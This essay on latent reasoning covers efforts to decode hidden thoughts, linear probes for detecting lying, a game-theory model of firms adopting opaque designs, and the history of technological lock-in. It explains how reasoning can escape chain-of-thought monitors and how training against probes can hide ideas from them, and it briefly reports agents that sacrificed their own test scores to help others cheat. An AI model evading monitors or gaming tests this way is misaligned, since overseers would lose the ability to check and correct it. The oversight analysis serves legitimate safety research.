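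| Model | Feeds hidden states back? | Arithmetic accuracy | Accuracy with thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | Yes | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Coconut | Yes | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with its training stages mixed | Yes | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Placeholder tokens | No | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Removing the placeholders lowered performance by 5 percentage points, while removing CODI's thoughts lowered it by 16, although the placeholders had looked more like written reasoning. The mixed version of Coconut did better without its thoughts, possibly because its training had left it able to write the steps out instead. Aswal and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat latent thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation", and should test what they find in them by changing it and observing the model's behaviour.

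Cywiński and colleagues' patching experiment passes that test, at least for short problems, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe's checks pass only part of it. Changing the question shows that the decoded number depends on the question, but the model might do the real calculation elsewhere and leave a copy of the result in its thoughts. These studies suggest that researchers can partly read two small families of models, on school arithmetic, when they already know roughly what to look for.

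### Monitoring activations

An overseer might not need to reconstruct a model's reasoning. With activation monitoring, the overseer checks the model's hidden states for particular warning signs, usually with a linear probe. To build a probe for lying, researchers collect hidden states from cases where a model lies and cases where it doesn't, and find a direction w along which the two groups differ. For each new hidden state h, the probe calculates the score w · h and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. This takes little compute, and in principle it works whether or not the model writes anything.

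The Astral Codex Ten explainer *The Story So Far* describes some weaknesses of probes. The examples used to build a probe can't cover every situation, and a model may represent one idea in several directions, especially a complicated one such as an ethical idea. If developers also penalize a model whenever the probe finds the idea, training may move the idea to where the probe can't detect it. Training on the chain of thought carries much the same risk.

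A probe also detects only what it was built to detect. Before July 2026, probably no one would have thought to build one for agents that sacrifice their own test scores to help a group of strangers cheat. People discovered this behavior because the agents had written about it. Other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, split hidden states into many features without anyone choosing in advance what to look for, but someone then has to work out what each feature means.

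In September 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra still listed activation monitoring among the alternatives the company was investigating. Tomek Korbak, then working on the problem at OpenAI, wrote that CoT monitoring "has no good substitute now". OpenAI had suggested in 2025 that researchers could run its monitorability evaluations on monitors that read hidden states, which would measure both approaches on the same scale.

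### Whether to rely on a brittle tool

The news about Astra's design also set off a public argument about how hard developers should try to keep chains of thought readable. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that chain of thought had always been too fragile to serve as a backstop for long-term safety. Achiam thought the effort to protect it had been worthwhile, but objected to making readable reasoning a principle for everyone to organise around. Achiam argued that any strategy that depended on readable reasoning would eventually fail, and might give people false comfort in the meantime.

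Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, largely agreed. In roon's view, readable reasoning is a by-product of current training methods and will break at some point, though it hasn't yet. roon argued that developers have to preserve some way to monitor models, and that interpretability is the lasting solution. roon predicted that within a year, monitors based on hidden states would be at least as good as CoT monitors in every respect, but added that this was not the view of OpenAI's alignment team.

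Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a useful tool shouldn't be broken early just because it will eventually fail, when nothing is ready to replace it. Shavit also rejected the charge that the approach was unsound, since researchers, many at OpenAI, had developed ways to measure how far one can rely on it. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-authored the CODI patching study, called CoT "our best current tool" for safety and interpretability. Nanda wasn't very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective depth, but feared a gradual move towards many more loops.

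Achiam and Shavit disagree less than their tone suggests. Achiam didn't propose discarding the text, and Shavit didn't claim that it would last. But Achiam expects an agreement to protect the text to tie companies to a method that is going to fail, whereas Shavit thinks it would preserve a working method while they look for another. The evidence so far favours Shavit in the short term, because monitors do much better with the text than without it, and attempts to read latent reasoning have succeeded only on small models and easy problems. It doesn't refute Achiam's prediction that the method will eventually fail. If that prediction is right, overseers would lose only the remaining years of useful text if companies chose an opaque architecture.

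Ryan Greenblatt doubted that interpretability would work well enough within a year for roon's forecast to come true. Greenblatt also pointed out that it could come true for a bad reason, if monitors that read hidden states overtook CoT monitors because the chain of thought had lost nearly all its value. Greenblatt was also uneasy about relying on one AI to decode another's activations. When a model translates a chain of thought for an overseer, a person can still read the original.

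## Efficiency gains and the incentive to give up readable reasoning

Written reasoning is useful to overseers, but developers pay for every token of it. The second premise of the lock-in argument is that designs with less text cut costs or improve performance, and the third is that competing developers will adopt such designs even for a small gain.

### What written reasoning costs

A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. A model with 50 billion parameters therefore does about 100 billion operations for each token, and a thousand trillion for 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

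For every token, the chips have to fetch the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. At one byte per weight, that is 50 gigabytes per token. If the memory delivers 5,000 gigabytes a second, each fetch takes 10 milliseconds, so 10,000 tokens take 100 seconds. A company can serve many users with the same fetch, which lowers the cost per user but doesn't shorten anyone's wait. Splitting the model across more chips shortens the wait, but the company has to pay for the extra chips.

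Each new token also takes more computation than the last, because attention reads the stored results for all earlier tokens. A chain of n tokens takes about n²/2 such reads, or 50 million for 10,000 tokens and 200 million for 20,000. The stored results also take up memory that could be used to serve other users.

Latent reasoning doesn't automatically avoid these costs. A continuous thought takes a full pass through the model, just as a word does, so Coconut saves money only by taking fewer steps. A looped transformer does more computation per token. Kahn reports that looping can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, but it does so only if the extra loops allow the model to be smaller or to write less. A 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens takes 60,000 layer steps. If it ran every layer twice, it would have to finish within 500 tokens to break even. Looping is certain to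 save only storage, because the model has fewer layers to store.

### The bandwidth argument

People who think text is a wasteful medium for reasoning often compare how much information a token and a hidden state can carry. A choice among V options carries at most log₂ V bits. For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a hidden state of 8,000 numbers at 16 bits each:

- token: log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits
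- hidden state: 8,000 × 16 = 128,000 bits

A model's hidden state can hold about 7,300 times as much information as a token. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a 2025 forum post, lists this difference first among the reasons to expect models to move away from reasoning in text. It quotes the scenario *AI 2027*, which points out that a token carries about as much information as one of the thousands of numbers in a hidden state.

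The usable difference is much smaller. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a language model can recover from one input vector. For each text, they searched for the vector that best made the model reproduce it, without changing the model itself. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens this way. The 1-billion-parameter Llama's vectors could in theory hold 32,768 bits, but the best ones supplied only about 2,100 bits about passages from books, or 6.5% of the limit. At that rate, the hidden state in the example would hold about 8,300 bits, or 470 times as much as a token.

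Even that is optimistic, because the search ran separately for every text, whereas a reasoning model has to produce each vector in a single pass. According to Kuratov and colleagues, networks that learn to compress text can typically fit no more than about ten tokens into a vector without loss. Some fit up to 480, but lose substantial quality. For exact reasoning, ten is a more realistic guide than 7,300.

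The comparison also leaves out attention, which still lets higher layers read the hidden states computed for earlier tokens. Writing in tokens therefore limits what can return to the bottom layers for more processing, but has much less effect on what the model can remember.

Discarding information by writing reasoning as tokens can even help. If every step of a hidden calculation made a number 1% too large, the result would be 2.7 times too large after 100 steps. A model that writes "282" starts its next step from exactly 282. Choosing tokens at random is also useful. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, prove that written reasoning can use random sampling to estimate counts, while latent reasoning is more efficient at computations that can run in parallel.

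In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how much a wider channel helps, using their design that mixes the last hidden state into each new token. They could switch this feedback off in the finished model, which separates the effect of the channel from that of the extra training. The table shows their results for models with 1 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens and then fine-tuned to follow instructions.

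| Test | Ordinary model | Feedback model, switched off | Feedback model, switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 62.9% | 64.5% | 67.9% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 42.4% | 43.8% | 45.6% |
| HumanEval (programming, three attempts) | 37.2% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| MBPP (programming, three attempts) | 38.6% | 38.4% | 39.8% |

Switching on a channel with a theoretical capacity thousands of times greater than text raised scores by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points. In a model trained on twice as much text with the same schedule, it raised the GSM8K score by 3.1 points and each programming score by less than 1 point, but slightly lowered the MATH-500 score. Larger models might learn to use the channel better, but these results don't support the idea that a model loses nearly everything it has worked out when it writes text.

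### What has held developers back

The main obstacle is the loss of parallel training, which also slowed Coconut. Ordinary training can process all 8,192 positions of a long passage at once. If each position depends on the finished hidden state of the previous one, training takes 8,192 passes in a row, and most of the chips' capacity goes unused. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes early systems that ran these passes in sequence and newer ones that approximate the hidden states, trading accuracy against computation.

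Wang and colleagues approximate them by running a passage through the model, moving every final hidden state one position to the right, and running the passage again with those states as extra input. Each run handles all positions in parallel. They used one run for 75% of the training batches, two for 22% and three for 3%, an average of 0.75 + 0.44 + 0.09 = 1.28 runs per batch. Such training was once impractical but now takes 28% more computation than usual, at least for a small model.

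This shortcut may also limit what the model learns, because k parallel runs carry information across only k − 1 of the links between tokens. In four solutions to mathematics problems, averaging 420 tokens, Wang and colleagues found that three parallel runs predicted the same next token as the real step-by-step process 99.88% of the time. Three runs could not have reproduced a hidden calculation that needed a hundred trips through the layers, so the model had apparently learned to use only short hidden chains. A developer who wanted long ones would probably need much more sequential training.

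There are also no examples of latent reasoning to imitate, so Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) turns written steps into hidden states and supplies those during training. Because the steps are known in advance, the model can train on all of them in parallel. But this method also needs written reasoning for every example, and it trains the model to predict that text.

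Long recurrences are also unstable. The error signal used in training passes back through every step, and each step multiplies it by some factor. A factor of 1.1 makes the signal almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps, and a factor of 0.9 nearly eliminates it. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained with at most two runs per passage became unstable when they ran it for longer. Adding the small share of three-run batches fixed this, but the researchers don't know exactly why.

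As with looped models, developers can cut the error signal off early. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), sending the signal back through only the last five continuous thoughts reduced peak memory to 27% and the time per training step to 63%, but lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. The model still had to produce all its thoughts one after another.

Some of these obstacles matter less for reinforcement learning, where the model has to write its attempts one token at a time anyway. *13 Arguments* estimates that companies until recently used about 100 times as much computing for pretraining as for later training, and that xAI seemed to have used equal amounts for the two with Grok 4. A follow-up by the same writer, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, speculates that this shift might explain why a technique that academics had studied since 2023 reached a frontier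 model only in 2026. But reinforcement learning also adds a difficulty. If the model in training is not the exact version that wrote an attempt, the software has to reconstruct the hidden states for that attempt one token at a time. Wang and colleagues propose shortcuts but haven't tested them.

### How small is the gain?

Estimates for looping at equal computation range from a loss to a saving of 18%. Schwethelm and colleagues found a loss for ordinary dense models, and a model with four loops still trailed by about the same amount when they trained it with roughly 20 times their largest previous training budget. A better connection between loops narrowed the gap. Four passes through a block were then worth about 2.5 different blocks instead of 1.9, as their exponent φ rose from 0.46 to 0.65. *SMELT* reports savings of 6.8% to 18.0% for mixtures of experts, though on the company's own data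 and baseline design. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) calls the controlled comparisons "more mixed" than the early results.

Larger figures circulated when people were guessing at Astra's design. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* repeats an estimate that a looped model with 10 trillion parameters could perform like an ordinary one with 13.8 trillion. The factor of 1.38 matches Schwethelm and colleagues' formula for two loops (2^0.46 ≈ 1.38). But running the whole model twice takes as much computing power as running an ordinary model with 20 trillion parameters. The design would therefore save memory, but a company short of computing power would be worse off using it.

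One way to judge the *SMELT* result is to convert it into time. If general progress halves the computation needed for a given quality every eight months, a saving of 6.8% equals three to four weeks of progress, and a saving of 18% equals about ten weeks. Calling that "small" seems fair. On a $1 billion training run, however, the saving would be $68 million to $180 million, enough to interest a company.

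The gain from feeding hidden states forward may be somewhat larger. Wang and colleagues' model, trained on 200 billion tokens, roughly matched an ordinary model trained on 400 billion. Their model used about a quarter less computation, counting the extra runs and the later training stages. The comparison favors their model, though, because the ordinary model's additional computation went toward training on more text when it had already seen a great deal. A larger ordinary model would probably have been harder to match.

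The second premise holds only in a limited form. Developers can get a modest gain by moving a little reasoning out of the text, but nobody has published a gain on hard tasks from a model near frontier scale that gives up written reasoning altogether.

A small gain, however, can come with a large loss of readability. Two loops at most double the steps a model can take between tokens. Feeding the hidden state forward adds less than 1% to the computation needed to write each token, but it removes the limit on hidden steps. A company could make that change to gain a few points on a programming test.

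### Four firms and a shared loss

Whether companies would take such a gain depends on who bears the harm. Suppose four firms can each raise their own payoff by 3 by adopting an opaque design. Each adoption also lowers every firm's payoff by 1.5, including the adopter's, because outside evaluators and governments learn less about what AI systems are doing, and an accident at one firm can damage them all.

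If k other firms adopt, a firm that keeps its readable reasoning gets −1.5k, while a firm that adopts gets 3 − 1.5(k + 1). Adopting therefore leaves a firm better off by 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, however many others adopt.

| Other firms adopting | Keep the text | Adopt | Adopt, with a private cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −3 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| 3 | −4.5 | −3 | −5 |

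All four firms adopt and end at −3 each, although they would have ended at 0 if none had adopted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even when every firm is careful and understands the danger, because each does better by adopting, regardless of what the others do.

The last column subtracts a private loss of 2 from the result of any firm that adopts, because a firm also needs to read its own models. Adopting then changes a firm's result by 3 − 2 − 1.5 = −0.5, so no firm adopts, even without an agreement. More generally, a firm adopts if its gain minus its private loss is more than 1.5. If that difference is also less than 6, every firm adopts and all of them end up worse off than if none had.

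Some people predict a race to give up readable reasoning, and others reply that unmonitorable models are bad products. They mostly disagree about how much developers themselves would lose. *13 Arguments* gives several reasons to think the loss would be considerable. Developers and customers use the reasoning to find out why a model ignored an instruction. Developers also use it to detect misuse and to train later models. A commenter adds that a model can find errors in its own written reasoning and provide corrected text for further training.

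OpenAI's conduct suggests that keeping reasoning readable requires some sacrifice. According to Kahn, the company says it is putting significant resources into monitoring chains of thought in real time, and its researchers say it limited the looping in Astra to keep the reasoning legible. If it did limit the looping for that reason, it gave up at least some possible efficiency.

The reply is strongest against a fully opaque model and weaker against gradual change. A model with two loops still writes out most of its reasoning and is nearly as easy to debug as before, so a firm loses almost nothing by taking the first step. A firm that moves one step at a time would eventually stop, when the next step would lose it more than it gained. But it would stop later than the firms as a group would want, because it ignores the losses it imposes on the others.

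A developer's private loss from giving up readable reasoning also excludes harm to others. In the Hugging Face attack, much of the harm fell on a company other than OpenAI. The private loss shrinks if chains of thought become less informative as models improve, even though nothing has replaced them.

A large enough gain would also overcome it. If the gain in the example rose from 3 to 5, a firm would again be 1.5 better off adopting, and all four firms would again end at −3. *13 Arguments* is undecided about whether neuralese will win, but doubts that companies would keep readable reasoning for long if the alternative turned out to be much more capable.

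Competition for customers can change the result even when the gain stays at 3. Suppose a firm that keeps its text loses another 0.5 in sales for every rival that adopts. With the private cost of 2 included, the advantage of adopting becomes −0.5 + 0.5k, where k is the number of rivals that have already adopted. The first firm to adopt is worse off for doing so. Once one firm has adopted, the others are indifferent, and once two have, the remaining firms do better by following. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which no firm adopts and one in which every firm does and ends up at −5. This version best fits the fears about precedent that Kahn reports. A single firm that misjudges its own interest, or that gains more than the others would, could start a change that its rivals would not have started.

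The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle which version is closest to the real market. Kahn reports complaints about AI bills, but these don't show how many customers would switch to save 10% or 20%, or whether they would accept reasoning that the developer can't check.

Research on the milder designs is competitive. Gao and colleagues at IQuest published Loopie in July, and the ByteDance and Microsoft papers followed in August, all before the news about Astra, so OpenAI's choice may have encouraged other companies but didn't create their interest. Longer hidden chains have attracted much smaller investments. Wang and colleagues say theirs is the largest pretraining effort on feeding hidden states from one token to the next, and their model had only 1 billion parameters.

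## Path dependence and lock-in in the history of technology

Competition can push firms into a technology, but it doesn't explain why they would stay with it once most preferred another. In the 1980s economists began to model how users get stuck with a technology, using typewriters, railways and cars as examples.

An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on the order of earlier events and not only on the merits of the options. David (1985) stresses in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that those events can lie far in the past and owe a lot to chance. One possible result is lock-in, where switching takes more money or effort than any single user will spend.

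A technology can be popular without being locked in. Most cutlery is stainless steel, but anyone who prefers silver can switch tomorrow and keep using the same plates. Lock-in also differs from a race, in which competitors do something because their rivals do. Two shops that each stay open until midnight because the other does could both close at ten if they agreed to. With lock-in, switching would be hard even if the rivals disappeared, because of what people have learned, bought or built.

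Suppose 100 offices exchange files in an old format. A new one would be worth 5 more to each office if they all used it, and converting costs each office 2. If they all converted together, each would be 3 better off. But an office that converts alone pays the 2 and can't exchange files with the other 99, so none of them converts. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes this kind of situation as a Nash equilibrium that is worse than another available outcome. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by changing course alone. If converting cost 8 instead of 2, the offices would be right to keep the old format, even though the new one is better.

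### Two technologies and two kinds of user

The standard model comes from Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Economists usually cite the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Each user's old machine wears out at some point, and the user then has to choose A or B and keep it. Half the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. For a user who prefers A, the payoffs are:

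- from A: a + r × n_A
- from B: b + r × n_B

Here a and b are what the technologies are worth to this user with no other adopters, n_A and n_B are the numbers who have already chosen each, and r is what each earlier adopter adds. The user abandons A when B's payoff is higher, which happens when:

n_B − n_A > (a − b) / r

Suppose a user values technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. The user picks B only if it has over 20 more adopters than A, since (10 − 8) / 0.1 = 20. With 30 adopters of A and 45 of B, A is worth 13 and B is worth 12.5, so the user still picks A. If B has 55 adopters instead, it is worth 13.5, and the user picks B.

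Once B leads by more than 20, both kinds of user choose it, and its lead can only grow. Similarly, if the users who prefer B value it at 9 and A at 8, they switch to A once it leads by more than 10. The market therefore locks in when A is 11 ahead or B is 21 ahead. Until then, each new user is equally likely to move the lead one step toward A or one step toward B. The standard gambler's ruin formulas give A a 21/32 chance of winning, or about 66%, and the contest lasts 21 × 11 = 231 adoptions on average. Somebody who knew every user's preferences could calculate these odds but couldn't predict which technology would win.

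The model also shows why a small subsidy can work early but not late. Paying people 0.5 to choose A raises the threshold in the first example from 20 to 25, which could change the outcome while A and B are close. Once B is 100 adoptions ahead, even a user who prefers A gets 8 more from B, so winning that user back takes a subsidy of more than 8, and the amount needed rises by 0.1 with each further adoption.

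Lock-in doesn't happen if adoption makes a technology less attractive. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites, so users turn to whichever power source is less widely used, and the market ends up shared. Two technologies can also share a market if the benefits of further adoption run out. Arthur points to cotton spinning, where two kinds of machine coexisted into the 1920s because one worked well with a narrow range of cotton and the other could handle more grades.

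### Why adoption can make a technology better

The number r in the model stands for several processes. One is learning. Engineers improve a machine by seeing how it performs in use, as they did with supersonic aircraft, so the technology with more users improves faster. Another is scale, since a factory or railway spreads its fixed costs over more customers as it grows.

Compatible equipment and skills matter too. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a railway, which gains from using the same track gauge as the lines it connects to. The gain grows with the number of those lines. Economists call this a network externality, because each new user benefits the existing ones without being paid for it.

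Expectations can add to all of these effects. Someone buying equipment that has to last for years will care what others buy. If most buyers expect one technology to win, they choose it for that reason and make the forecast come true. A small lead may then be enough for it to win, and Arthur found that even rational forecasts can make lock-in more likely.

A latecomer can sometimes overcome the leader's advantages in learning and scale by copying the leader's methods or raising enough money for a large factory. Getting thousands of customers to replace their equipment and learn new skills is harder, because they may see no reason to change.

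### The typewriter keyboard

QWERTY, the standard English keyboard layout, is named after the first six letters in its top row. David explains its history in terms of compatibility and skill. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer and by David's count the fifty-second person to invent the typewriter, applied for a patent in 1867. The metal bars that carried the letters tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes spent six years rearranging an originally alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jamming. Mechanics at Remington, the arms maker that bought the manufacturing rights, completed the layout in 1873.

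QWERTY didn't have much of a lead at the start of the 1880s, when probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines existed in the United States. Several rival typewriters had no typebars to jam, and some of these used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of non-typebar machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

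In David's account, QWERTY became locked in because of touch typing, which developed in the late 1880s on Remington machines. Employers then wanted typewriters that trained typists could use, and learners wanted the skill that employers were looking for, so the cost of using QWERTY fell as it spread. Because typists couldn't easily unlearn a layout and manufacturers could change theirs cheaply, it was profitable for manufacturers to adapt their machines to the typists.

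David calls the result standardisation on "the wrong system". His evidence is mainly the Dvorak keyboard, which August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s. He cites its speed records and US Navy experiments from the 1940s that reportedly showed that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work.

### What the typing trials found

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis searched for the Navy report, which many economists had cited but few seemed to have read, and eventually got a copy from a group of Dvorak enthusiasts in Vermont. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) concluded that there was "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was the worse layout. The figures below come from *Typing Errors* (1996), their version of the case for general readers, published in Reason.

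| Trial | Typists | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, 1944, Dvorak | 14 | 83 hours | From 32 to 56 words a minute, up 75% |
| Navy, 1944, QWERTY | 18 | Not given | From 29 words a minute, up 28% |
| US government, 1956, Dvorak | 10 | Over 100 hours | Back to their old QWERTY speed |
| Western Electric, 1973, Dvorak | 6 | 104 hours | 2.6% faster than on QWERTY |
| Oregon State University, 1978, Dvorak | Not given | 100 hours | Up to 97.6% of their old QWERTY speed |

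The Navy compared the two groups unfairly. It scored the Dvorak typists on their first and last tests. For the QWERTY typists it averaged the first four tests and the last four, because three of them had started with a net speed of zero. Averaging the early tests alone cut the measured improvement by almost half. The report doesn't explain how the Navy chose either group, and it gives no aptitude scores for the QWERTY typists. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and, according to a later researcher, ran this one.

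Earle Strong tested the Dvorak keyboard in a 1956 trial for the US General Services Administration. Ten typists retrained on Dvorak until they matched their old QWERTY speeds. Strong then gave them further training alongside ten equally skilled typists who had stayed with QWERTY, and the QWERTY group improved faster. He concluded that the government would never recover the cost of switching.

Liebowitz and Margolis also ask whether the Navy's result is believable. If employers could recover the cost of retraining in ten working days, they would recover it at least 23 times in a year, and those with large typing pools had a strong incentive to notice. David's partial answer was that firms hesitate to pay for skills that employees can take elsewhere. But a firm that recovered its investment in ten days would come out ahead even if the typist left after a few weeks.

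The popular story that QWERTY prevailed because one touch typist won a contest in Cincinnati in July 1888 is also simpler than the historical record. Newspapers of the time reported many contests. In February 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout, and a colleague typed 129 words a minute blindfolded on the same make of machine. Touch typing was therefore not confined to QWERTY, although QWERTY may still have had more typists and schools.

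According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak's supporters in turn accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out awkward facts about Strong. They usually say that Strong had opposed new keyboards years before the trial and didn't keep the raw data. If so, neither of the most famous trials was run by someone neutral. But the two smaller studies from the 1970s also found little or no gain after about 100 hours, which makes a large advantage for Dvorak unlikely.

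Most of these trials tested people who already knew QWERTY, so they are better evidence of how hard it is to switch from it than of which layout a beginner should learn. Liebowitz and Margolis rely on studies of finger movements for the second question, and these put the differences between layouts at a few percentage points. They add that computer users can change layouts for free and rarely do, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because David's explanation rested on the cost of retraining people, not the cost of machines.

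### Submarines and power stations

Nuclear reactors are a more consequential case. Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which cool the fuel with ordinary water. Gas-cooled designs seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. The magazine describes Robin Cowan's 1990 study of light water's success as a landmark, and agrees with Cowan that the reasons for that success had little to do with the technology itself.

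In the early 1950s the US Navy wanted a reactor for submarines, and light water suited it because such a reactor could be compact. *Nautilus* went to sea with one in 1955. When the American government wanted to demonstrate civilian nuclear power quickly, this was the design its engineers knew best. The country's first large civilian plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, opened in 1957 with a reactor derived from naval work. Westinghouse and General Electric had gained experience with light water at public expense. In the 1960s they sold complete plants to power companies at fixed prices. They lost money on these plants, but each one added to their experience and made the next buyer more confident. France, which had developed its own gas-cooled reactors, switched to light water at the end of the decade.

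Learning and expectations mattered more here than compatibility, since a power station doesn't have to match its neighbour. In Cowan's later model of the process, each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about how good it is, so buyers tend to return to the one they know. A better design may therefore never get enough trials for buyers to learn that it is better.

This also makes it hard to say whether light water was a mistake. The Navy's requirements differed from those of a power company, which has plenty of room and cares more about the cost of electricity. But engineers built far fewer gas-cooled and heavy-water plants, and nobody knows how cheap or reliable those would have become with the same investment. The case for path dependence is strong, but without that comparison nobody can show that the world ended up with the wrong reactor.

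### When is lock-in an error?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. They accuse other economists of using evidence for the milder kinds to support the strongest, and they consider this the central weakness of the literature.

- **First degree: the past matters but does no harm.** Somebody parts their hair on the left one day and keeps doing so for life. The right would have been just as good.
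- **Second degree: the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known.** People regret it later and would find it expensive to change. Given what they knew, they still chose sensibly.
- **Third degree: the error was avoidable.** A better option was known and feasible, either when people chose or later, and they failed to take it.

Only third-degree path dependence is a market failure that someone could have corrected. Judging by the typing trials, QWERTY is probably a first-degree case, or at worst a mild second-degree one. Light-water reactors could be a second-degree case. Calling them third-degree would require evidence that decision-makers knew of a better reactor, or at least could have tested the alternatives at a reasonable cost.

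Liebowitz and Margolis then argue that avoidable errors should be rare, using an example from Arthur's 1989 article. The first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B improves faster and is better once more than 30 people have adopted it. If everyone considers only the current payoff, everyone chooses A. But if adopters can all see that B will be better, and each benefits from later adoptions, they can choose B from the start. If nobody can see it, choosing A is bad luck. Choosing A is an avoidable error only if someone knows B will be better and doesn't act on that knowledge, even though they could profit from it.

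In Arthur's model nobody owns the technologies, so nobody can profit from getting people to adopt the one that would be better in the long run. Suppose A is worth 10 to its first adopter and B is worth 4, and each adoption adds 0.1 to the value of A or 0.3 to the value of B. A company that owned B could pay the first adopter 6 to make up the difference, the second 5.7, and so on. After 20 adopters, B would be worth 10 and the payments, which total 63, could stop. Over 100 adoptions, B produces 390 more in total than A does, so the company could recover its costs by charging later users. A's owner might respond with discounts, but has less to gain and so can afford less. Owners can do something like this with patents, introductory prices and leases.

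The argument works well where somebody owns the better technology and its benefits go to paying customers. It applies much less to a keyboard layout whose patent has expired, or to a technology whose main advantage is that it harms other people less, since no company can charge those people for the benefit.

Liebowitz and Margolis also count the cost of organising a switch. If getting everyone to move together would cost more than the move is worth, they conclude that the users are right to stay. This is consistent, but it comes close to making avoidable lock-in impossible by definition, because any error that has survived can be attributed to the cost of correcting it. It also makes what counts as an error depend partly on institutions, since a government that can order a change cheaply may make an improvement possible where none was before.

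Even a second-degree case can matter to someone choosing today. People who know that they might regret a decision, and that it will be expensive to reverse, have a reason to pay to keep alternatives available. *Entrapment in large technology systems* draws this lesson from THORP, a British plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Investors and politicians had to commit themselves to the project for it to be built, but such commitments can keep an inferior technology going long after it should have been abandoned, especially when its producers are close to the state.

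### Later replies

In 1985, David was more cautious than many who later cited his article, and called it an open question how much of the world works like QWERTY. He maintained in replies to critics, such as *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999), that path dependence describes how a process unfolds and doesn't by itself imply a bad result. That is a fair reading of the mathematics, since the market in Arthur's model locks in to one technology whether or not it is the better one. But it gives up much of what had made the keyboard story famous. *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin, 2001) treats the two sides as holding different views of how markets work, which helps explain why evidence about typists didn't end the argument.

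Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan studied the question in 2009 by setting up laboratory markets in which people chose between competing products. They found no case where participants stuck with the inferior one. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), they concluded that lock-in to a worse product is more a worry for theorists than a problem in real markets. The experiment is good evidence that people can coordinate on a better option when they can see it, but weaker evidence about skills and equipment built up over decades, which people in a laboratory don't have to give up.

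Spulber, in *Unlocking Technology*, goes further and calls theories of lock-in fundamentally flawed. In Spulber's view, markets coordinate the adoption of new technology well, and governments that try to correct them are likely to discourage innovation. The keyboard dispute also continues. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, blame David's article for entrenching many people's misconceptions.

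### Technologies that people did leave

Sony's Betamax video recorder had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years after its launch in 1975. Then RCA began to sell recorders in the rival VHS format, which could record for four hours compared with Betamax's two, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Liebowitz and Margolis use the case to show that an early lead needn't last. Relatively few households owned a recorder yet, so most future buyers had nothing to abandon. Buyers also cared about recording time and could easily compare it.

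Once nearly everyone has adopted a technology, abandoning it usually takes coordination. A driver gains nothing by switching to the right side of the road while everyone else drives on the left. Sweden switched all its traffic to the right in a single night in September 1967, after years of preparation, although voters had overwhelmingly rejected the idea in 1955.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were more deeply entrenched. They don't burn and aren't very toxic, and from the 1930s manufacturers designed refrigerators and air conditioners around them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. It originally required richer countries to halve their use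 of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out by 1996 in richer countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

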